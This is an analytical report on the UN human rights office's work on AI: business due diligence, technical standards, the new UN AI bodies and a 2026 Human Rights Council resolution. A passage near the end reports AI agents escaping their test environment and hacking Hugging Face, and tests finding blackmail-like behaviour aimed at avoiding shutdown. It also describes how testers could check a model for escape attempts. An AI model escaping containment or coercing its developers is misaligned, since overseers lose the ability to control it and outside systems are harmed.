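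The Spanish data protection authority fined the national football league over biometric identification in stadiums, alleging that the league had not first assessed the effect on data protection. The league disputed the fine, arguing that it was not responsible for processing the data. The Working Group cites the case to show how a company can try to pass responsibility to others in the chain.

Smaller companies often lack staff who understand either the software or human rights. Public authorities can have the same problem. A procurement specialist warned at the 2019 session in Berlin that governments often lack educated buyers, and the Working Group found six years later that public buyers still had little time or expertise to question what vendors told them.

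In addition to due diligence, the Working Group recommended that governments make companies and public authorities carry the burden of proof when someone alleges that AI has caused harm, because the victim usually cannot see how the system works. It also called for international red lines against uses such as predictive policing and real-time remote facial recognition. Its position on facial recognition goes further than the moratorium OHCHR proposed in 2021.

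### Why technical standards matter

A company that wants to respect privacy may still depend on technology that other people designed. Engineers from many companies and countries agree on technical standards so that their products work together. Four of the main organisations that set these standards are the International Telecommunication Union (ITU, a UN agency), the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) and the engineers' association IEEE.

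Standard-setting bodies make choices that can affect millions of people who have never heard of them. OHCHR's *Human rights and technical standard-setting processes for new and emerging digital technologies* (2023) gives the example of HTTP, the standard that browsers use to request web pages. HTTP did not include encryption, so anyone who intercepted the traffic could read it, and this helped governments carry out mass surveillance. Most web services have since switched to HTTPS, which encrypts the traffic, so their users gained privacy without having to do anything.

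A standard can also help people challenge a government. In 2015 the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which maintains many of the internet's standards, introduced error code 451. A website can use it to tell visitors that a page is unavailable for legal reasons. Visitors then know the page was blocked rather than missing, and may be able to contest the decision.

The effect of an AI standard depends heavily on what it requires developers to measure. Suppose a standard for facial recognition at airport gates allows an average error rate of 1%. A system could meet it while making errors on 10% of people in a minority that makes up 5% of travellers, as long as the error rate for everyone else was only about 0.5%. The same system would not meet the standard if the 1% limit applied to each group separately.

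Standards are usually voluntary, but a company may be unable to compete without following them. Some governments make them compulsory or accept compliance as evidence that a company has obeyed the law. OHCHR warned that governments can in effect delegate decisions about rights to organisations that voters do not control, and said that governments remain bound by their human rights duties when they do so.

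### What OHCHR found in 2023

The Human Rights Council had asked OHCHR to examine the subject. The office held an expert consultation in February 2023 and collected written submissions. It focused on who writes standards and how, and did not try to measure how many standards harm human rights.

Few participants in standards-setting know much about human rights. Most are engineers, computer scientists or natural scientists, and many work for large companies. At IETF meetings, 38.9% of participants came from the United States and 9.7% from China, according to 2021 data. Women made up 27% of participants in ITU's standards study groups in 2022 and 2023. OHCHR found few if any standards bodies with a human rights policy, and none that systematically monitored how its standards affected people's rights after adoption.

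Taking part in setting technical standards is expensive. ITU charged most companies from developed countries 31,800 Swiss francs a year for membership of its standards sector, and universities from those countries 3,975 francs. Participants may also have to travel to meetings for many weeks each year. ISO and IEC admit only one member organisation per country, so a campaign group has to go through its national standards body. At ITU, governments can object to a group's membership.

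OHCHR recommended that standards bodies reduce or waive fees, pay for travel and publish their working documents. It said governments should include human rights experts in their delegations and refuse to support standards that could foreseeably lead to violations, and companies should assess the standards they propose the same way they assess their products. The office acknowledged that engineers cannot simply hard-code human rights into a standard, because much depends on how people later use the technology.

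The chairs of the IETF and its architecture board spoke at the consultation, according to the IETF's *UN report calls for new era for digital governance*. The Czech Republic sent OHCHR's report to ITU's governing council for information only, so the council did not have to act on it.

### The four steps Hicks proposed

Hicks made this argument to standards bodies in Geneva on 10 July 2025, at a session that OHCHR organised with ITU and the Freedom Online Coalition, a group of governments. According to the automatic transcript in Digital Watch's *Embedding Human Rights in AI Standards* (2025), Hicks asked the standards bodies to adopt human rights due diligence in four steps: identify and assess the risks to human rights, build the findings into their work, track whether this was effective, and report on how they had dealt with the risks. Hicks also wanted them to involve the people who know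 most about the effects.

A committee writing the airport standard could begin by asking travellers' and migrants' organisations what happens when a gate rejects someone. It might learn that officers treat rejected travellers as suspects. It could then require separate error rates for each group and a quick check by a trained officer. After airports adopted the standard, the committee would collect their results and revise the limits if one group still had more trouble. It would publish the results and explain why it accepted or rejected the organisations' proposals.

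The same four steps appear in OHCHR's 2023 recommendations, so Hicks was repeating a request the office had made two years earlier. The 2023 recommendations also asked standards bodies to screen new projects for high risks and to provide a remedy where a standard had caused harm.

Tracking would probably be the biggest change. A standards committee can discuss risks at its existing meetings, but it does not automatically receive data from the companies and authorities that use its standards. Someone would have to collect it, and users might not want to share evidence of their own failures.

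### Difficulties for standards bodies

Karen McCabe, who directs technology policy at IEEE, supported the aim but, like Kakkar at the risk management workshop, thought it would be difficult to turn broad rights into measurable requirements. In the airport example, the committee would still have to decide how large a difference between groups to allow.

Florian Ostmann of the Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for AI, made a point that partly answers this. He said that some of the most important standards concern management, and that people do not need to be computer scientists to write them. Such a standard could require a company to consult the people affected and record its decisions, without setting a number. But a company could follow the whole procedure and still release a harmful product.

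McCabe also said that people from different parts of the world interpret human rights differently, which matters because most standards bodies work by consensus. Hicks had argued elsewhere that all governments share the human rights framework. This shared framework gives a committee a common text to start from, but governments that all endorse privacy still disagree about encryption. Under consensus rules, a few determined opponents can weaken a requirement until it makes little difference. McCabe raised these two problems after Hicks had given the main talk, and Hicks did not return to them in the discussion.

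Ostmann explained why civil society groups struggle to take part in standards work. An AI company can justify the cost because it may benefit commercially, while a charity has to take the money from its other work. Many groups would therefore prefer one general standard on AI and human rights, so they could concentrate on a single project. But Ostmann's database already contained more than 250 AI standards, and companies often use narrower ones written for their own sector, so even an excellent general standard could have little effect if few companies used it.

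In 2023, OHCHR suggested lowering fees and funding travel. This would help, but it would not give a small organisation enough staff to follow dozens of committees. OHCHR also suggested that companies and governments send the human rights experts they already employ. That would be cheaper, but these experts would represent their employers rather than the people the technology affects.

A participant from the Czech Republic thought that human rights experts were arriving too late, and asked whether anyone was talking to the scientists who invent the technology. Hicks replied that many of those scientists work inside companies. The second phase of B-Tech's project on generative AI was trying to reach companies at the start of product development.

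This plan is reasonable because a model's training data is easier to change before training than after release. It depends on companies inviting OHCHR in while they still regard their work as secret.

### Evidence of change

The clearest results so far are changes in procedure. A few weeks before the July 2025 session, the group that oversees ITU's standards work between assemblies approved a work plan on human rights that ITU was developing with OHCHR. Tomas Lamanauskas, ITU's deputy secretary-general, told the session that the agency had surveyed the leaders of its study groups and was looking into training courses on human rights. Its member states had mentioned human rights in some of the resolutions they adopted in New Delhi in 2024.

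IEEE has gone further in the content of its standards. McCabe said it had about 100 standards in a series on topics such as bias, privacy and transparency. But IEEE began this work in 2016 or 2017, before B-Tech existed and well before OHCHR's report on standards, so OHCHR cannot take credit for it.

Some companies have changed how they use AI, but the Working Group found that many businesses were still at an early stage of identifying how the AI they use affects human rights. It reports that the clothing retailer H&M reviews its AI projects against a checklist and checks the products again after release. According to a submission cited by the Working Group, IBM improved a hiring tool after involving outsiders in testing it. In Spain, the delivery company Just Eat signed an agreement with workers in 2021 that created a commission to supervise changes to its algorithms. The Working Group does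 not attribute any of these changes to B-Tech, and the Spanish case suggests that workers with bargaining power can also obtain such changes.

Neither the Working Group nor any speaker at the July 2025 session named a product or technical standard that had changed because of B-Tech or OHCHR's 2023 report. Some changes may have gone unnoticed, since companies rarely explain why they dropped a feature and B-Tech's discussions with them are private. Standards would be easier to check, because the IETF and the World Wide Web Consortium publish much of their work and a researcher could compare drafts from before and after a human rights review. Many other standards bodies would first have to publish their working documents, as OHCHR asked them to in 2023.

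## Human rights in the UN's new AI institutions, 2023 to 2026

While OHCHR was asking companies and standards bodies to consider human rights, governments were negotiating how the UN itself should deal with AI. Between 2023 and 2026 they adopted several texts and created two new institutions. The texts refer to human rights, as Hicks had wanted, but do much less to meet OHCHR's other request, to stop particular uses of AI.

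### What OHCHR asked for and what governments adopted

The Human Rights Council first examined AI closely in July 2023, when its resolution on new digital technologies came up for renewal. The six sponsoring governments (Austria, Brazil, Denmark, Morocco, Singapore and South Korea) chose to focus on AI, according to Global Partners Digital (2023). The resolution called for "adequate explainability" of decisions that rely on AI. If software helps an official refuse someone a benefit, for example, that person should be able to learn why. The Council adopted the text by consensus, although China and India disassociated themselves, according to a news report on SpaceDaily.

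The resolution also asked OHCHR to map the UN's existing human rights work on digital technology. In its report, presented in 2024, the office blamed gaps in protection on poor implementation of existing duties. If that is right, governments need practical help applying the law more than another declaration of principles.

The UN General Assembly came closest to OHCHR's 2021 demands in March 2024. In a resolution on AI and sustainable development, it asked governments to "refrain from or cease" using AI systems that cannot comply with human rights law or that pose undue risks to people's rights. OHCHR had applied almost the same test, but it wanted governments to ban the systems that failed it and to suspend both the sale and use of high-risk systems. The Assembly's wording covers only use, so a government could follow it and still let a company export surveillance software.

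In *UN*, the free-expression organisation ARTICLE 19 urged governments to draw on the Assembly's resolution while negotiating the Global Digital Compact, a digital cooperation agreement that UN member states adopted in September 2024. The compact did not repeat the request to stop using unlawful systems. It commits governments to uphold human rights law throughout the life of a technology and to set up safeguards, oversight and ways to get a remedy. It also calls on companies to apply the UN Guiding Principles. OHCHR therefore got due diligence into the compact, but not a ban or a moratorium.

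The compact also recognised a new OHCHR service that advises governments and companies on human rights and digital technology. A ministry drafting a law on welfare software, for example, could ask the service which safeguards the law needs. In its June 2026 report on states' duties, OHCHR recommended that governments use this service, according to a summary by the University of Padova Human Rights Centre. The office also told governments to invest in independent risk assessments that involve the people affected, and to prevent excessive trade secrecy claims from blocking people's access to the courts.

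Member states gave the service no budget of its own. Under the compact, OHCHR should run it with existing resources and voluntary contributions, but the office has since had to cut staff. The Council keeps giving OHCHR more work. It has also asked for a comprehensive study of AI's role in spreading disinformation, according to Media Rights Agenda's *UN Human Rights Council Urges Governments to Respect, Protect Freedom of Expression*.

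### The Scientific Panel and the Global Dialogue

In July 2023, Türk suggested an international advisory body for particularly high-risk technologies, which could advise on how to bring regulation into line with human rights. That October, UN Secretary-General António Guterres appointed a group of experts to recommend how the world should govern AI. Their final report, published in September 2024, proposed a scientific panel and a regular policy dialogue. The compact committed governments to creating both, and the General Assembly did so on 26 August 2025 in resolution 79/325, as Telecom Live's *AI and the global rights mandate* records.

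The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has 40 members, who serve as individuals, not as government representatives. Their annual report summarises existing research on AI's benefits and risks. The General Assembly wanted the report to be relevant to policy without prescribing it. The Panel could report, for instance, that a system for screening asylum claims makes more errors in some languages, but it could not tell governments to stop using the system. It is therefore weaker than the body Türk had in mind.

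The Global Dialogue on AI Governance is an annual meeting of governments, companies, researchers and civil society. Its co-chairs write a non-binding summary of the discussion. The Assembly's list of subjects for the Dialogue includes human rights, transparency, accountability and human oversight. This guarantees human rights a place on the agenda, but as one subject among several, whereas OHCHR wants governments to consider them in every decision about AI.

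Both institutions deal only with civilian AI. CIVICUS Lens' *AI governance* criticises the UN's new arrangements and the EU's AI Act for leaving significant gaps, especially on military uses and surveillance. OHCHR's June 2026 report did discuss high-risk military uses, according to CADE.

### The human rights session in Geneva

The Dialogue met in Geneva in July 2026. OHCHR and the World Bank prepared its session on human rights, which Hicks opened and closed on 7 July. She led the session with two co-chairs, Linda Bonyo, founder of the African legal organisation Lawyers Hub, and Óscar López, Spain's digital minister.

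Türk opened the discussion by comparing AI with medicines. He said that a new drug can spend 10 to 15 years in trials and regulatory review, and that governments do not regard those checks as an obstacle to progress. According to the automatic transcript from UN Transcripts, he also defined human oversight as requiring a named person with the authority, competence, time and independence to change an AI system's decision or stop the system. Under this definition, a border officer with thirty seconds to approve each of the software's recommendations would not be providing human oversight.

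Several speakers described harm that people were already suffering. Sima Bahous, the head of UN Women, said that almost one in four of the women activists, human rights defenders and journalists the agency surveyed had experienced online violence involving AI. Elizabeth Tan of the UN refugee agency said that AI-generated content had contributed to hostility towards refugees in Libya. She also warned that a software error in an asylum case could affect whether someone enters a country, and that the person might never find out how officials reached the decision.

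Shumaila Hussaini Shahani of Tech Global Institute, a policy organisation, pointed out that many countries import AI models and use them in high-stakes settings without being able to test them first. She proposed publicly funded testing centres in each region. She also wanted developers to publish failure rates separately for different languages, regions and groups of people. A government could then see, for example, that a medical chatbot with a good average score was unreliable in the country's main language.

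The organisers had asked the audience what it wanted, and Hicks used the answers to close the session. To prevent harm, people favoured human rights due diligence, independent audits, and assessments of how AI affects children and women. Their priorities for the next two years were:

- clear legal obligations and red lines, meaning uses or capabilities of AI that governments agree to prohibit
- independent audits and testing
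- better ways to appeal a decision and obtain a remedy
- stronger human oversight of AI agents, which carry out tasks in many steps with little supervision.

Hicks connected the last point to autonomous weapons, which OHCHR also works on. These weapons are outside the Dialogue's remit but raise a similar problem, because a machine may act before anyone has time to intervene.

These answers are weak evidence of what the public wants, since they came from people who chose to attend a session on human rights. They do show that OHCHR's usual demands have support among people who follow the subject closely.

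Hicks said that for governments to get to red lines, some of those present would have to "put down their red lines" first. A single country, a group of countries or a group of NGOs could do this. The suggestion is practical because 193 governments would not have to agree before anyone acts. Two or three large countries could ban a use of AI at home and refuse to buy from companies that sell it elsewhere. But the governments most likely to volunteer are those that already accept the limit, and an NGO can state a red line but cannot enforce it.

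Jérôme Bellion-Jourdan of the Institute for Global Negotiation had just recommended a different approach, in which governments move away from fixed positions and look for agreements that benefit everyone. This works well when countries want different things, such as access to computing power for one and safety testing for another, but badly for a practice like mass surveillance, where one side wants a ban and the other wants the technology.

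Hicks also said that governments can check corporate power and their own uses of AI only if affected people have a voice. But Bonyo told the session that some Africans had struggled to get visas for Geneva. Bonyo wanted governments to disclose the algorithms that help decide who may travel.

### Present harm and loss of control

On 7 September 2026, Türk told the Human Rights Council that, like some people inside the industry, he feared that advanced AI "could pose an existential risk to humanity", according to the automatic transcript of his speech in Türk's *HRC63* (2026). He considered an AI system too powerful if it escapes its testing environment or blackmails its developers to avoid being turned off. He asked the countries that host or supply AI companies to agree on red lines, and called for independent verification and closer cooperation on security within the industry. He also promised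 to write to AI companies.

Türk did not explain how AI might endanger humanity. Reuters' *AI could pose 'existential' risk to humanity, UN rights chief warns* (2026) quotes a spokesperson for his office, who said that failures of powerful systems could disrupt critical infrastructure and democratic institutions. The spokesperson cited an incident in July, when a swarm of OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. Stanciuc's *UN rights chief calls for international red lines on AI* (2026) notes that OpenAI confirmed its AI had broken out of the isolated environment meant to contain it. Published tests at more than one company had also found behaviour resembling blackmail.

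The Hugging Face incident is good evidence that a developer can lose control of an AI system for a time. It is weaker evidence of a risk to human survival, because that would take far more than breaking into one company's computers. The Scientific Panel published a brief on the incident in September 2026, which UNRIC lists among the UN's documents on AI. The brief covers misalignment, where an AI system pursues goals its developers did not intend, and the risk of losing human control.

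Türk has warned of existential risk from AI, but working for Türk does not commit Hicks to that view. Hicks has instead emphasized people whom existing systems were already failing, both at the 2021 launch and in closing the July 2026 session. Hicks came closest to the subject of losing control when calling for stronger oversight of AI agents, but that was not a prediction that humans would lose control. Hicks did not mention extinction in the July 2026 closing remarks.

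Human rights organisations and AI safety researchers have often disagreed about which dangers deserve attention. In *UN Global Digital Compact*, the digital rights group Access Now argued in 2024 that AI governance based on human rights faced several threats, even though the EU and the Council of Europe had just adopted new rules. Campaigners often complain that talk of extinction draws money and political attention away from people whom AI has already harmed, and lets companies present themselves as guardians against a distant danger. Safety researchers reply that governments can deal with both problems, and that nobody could repair the damage after a catastrophe.

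The complaint is partly fair for an organisation as short-staffed as OHCHR, where anyone working on existential risk has less time for welfare algorithms. But the same measures often help with both. An independent auditor with access to a company's models could test them for discrimination and for attempts to escape. A person who can stop a system could protect a benefit claimant from a wrongful decision and a hospital from an out-of-control AI agent.

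In other cases, a government could achieve one aim without achieving the other. Face recognition cameras that do exactly what the police want pose no problem of control, but they can still frighten people away from a protest. Banning those cameras would not stop an AI agent from breaking into a power company.

Human rights law can cover catastrophic risk in principle. The UN committee that monitors the covenant on civil and political rights interprets the right to life as requiring governments to take reasonable measures against foreseeable threats, including those from private companies. Human rights due diligence also supports this, since it prioritizes the most severe harms and none would be more severe than human extinction. However, the probability of such a catastrophe is hard for a court to assess, because an event that has never happened has no record comparable to a welfare system's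 history of mistakes.

The two kinds of danger also need different red lines. A court can enforce a ban on a use, such as social scoring, by looking at what an authority did, but a ban on a capability, such as escaping a testing environment, requires someone to test for it before release. Independent testers might put a model in an isolated computer network, give it a task that would be easier with outside access, and see whether it tries to get out. Governments would have to agree in advance on how many attempts to allow and what a developer must do if the model succeeds. The test could be dangerous if the isolation failed.

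Türk's suggestion that host countries and suppliers act together suits this second kind of red line, because only a few countries have companies that build the most powerful models. The United States would be essential to any such agreement, but it has disengaged from the Human Rights Council and opposed Türk's reappointment, according to Reuters.

### The Council's first resolution devoted to AI

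Governments were bringing competing proposals on AI as the Council's session opened, according to Arete News' *U.N. rights chief pushes AI ‘red lines’* (2026). On 6 October 2026, the Council adopted resolution 63/15 without a vote. Bangladesh and other countries of the Global South led the work on it, according to Velez's *UN Human Rights Council once again navigates troubled waters* (2026).

The Council had adopted resolutions on new digital technologies in 2019, 2021, 2023 and 2025. They mostly treated AI as one technology among several, and their main effects included studies and consultations. The 2019 resolution asked the Council's expert advisory committee for a report, and in 2021 the Council requested the consultations on technical standards and technology companies that OHCHR later held. Resolution 63/15 is the first detailed resolution devoted entirely to AI and human rights, according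 to Yuval Shany's analysis for the Institute for Ethics in AI.

Its long preamble lists AI's benefits in areas such as health and education, then its dangers to privacy, free expression, equality, working conditions and participation in public life. It also mentions children, victims of racism and speakers of languages for which developers have little data. It calls for human rights due diligence, meaningful human oversight and effective remedies, all of which OHCHR had asked for.

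The 23 operative paragraphs, which set out what the Council wants governments to do, begin by confirming that international law applies to AI from design to use. They call on governments to consider human rights when they write rules for AI and to take appropriate measures against harm. These measures should reflect each country's circumstances and capacities. This flexibility is fair to a poor country that cannot afford a large regulator, but a government could also use it as an excuse for doing little.

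The resolution gives more weight to inequality between countries than Hicks's usual examples of surveillance and biased software do. Its sponsors wanted to prevent a few companies and countries from controlling the technology, and the preamble supports technology transfer and access to open models. This partly addresses the complaint at the Geneva session that many countries use AI they cannot test. With open models, a university in Dhaka could examine a system itself if it had the computers and staff.

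In a statement published in ISHR's *HRC63* (2026), civil society groups welcomed what the resolution says about economic and social rights and the environment, but regretted that it does not deal sufficiently with AI-enabled surveillance or with freedom of assembly and association. They also wanted stronger language on how AI increases the risks for historically marginalised groups. Surveillance of protests was central to OHCHR's call for a moratorium, so the resolution is least satisfactory on a subject where the office had made some of its most specific demands.

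Adoption without a vote means that no Council member insisted on one, but some governments may still not support every paragraph, as China and India showed in 2023. Council resolutions are also not binding, so someone whom an AI system has wrongly refused a visa cannot sue a government under the resolution.

Shany welcomes the resolution but thinks it falls short in several ways. He had argued for a more ambitious step, an international bill of human rights written specifically for AI, in *The Need for and Feasibility of an International AI Bill* (Shany, 2025).
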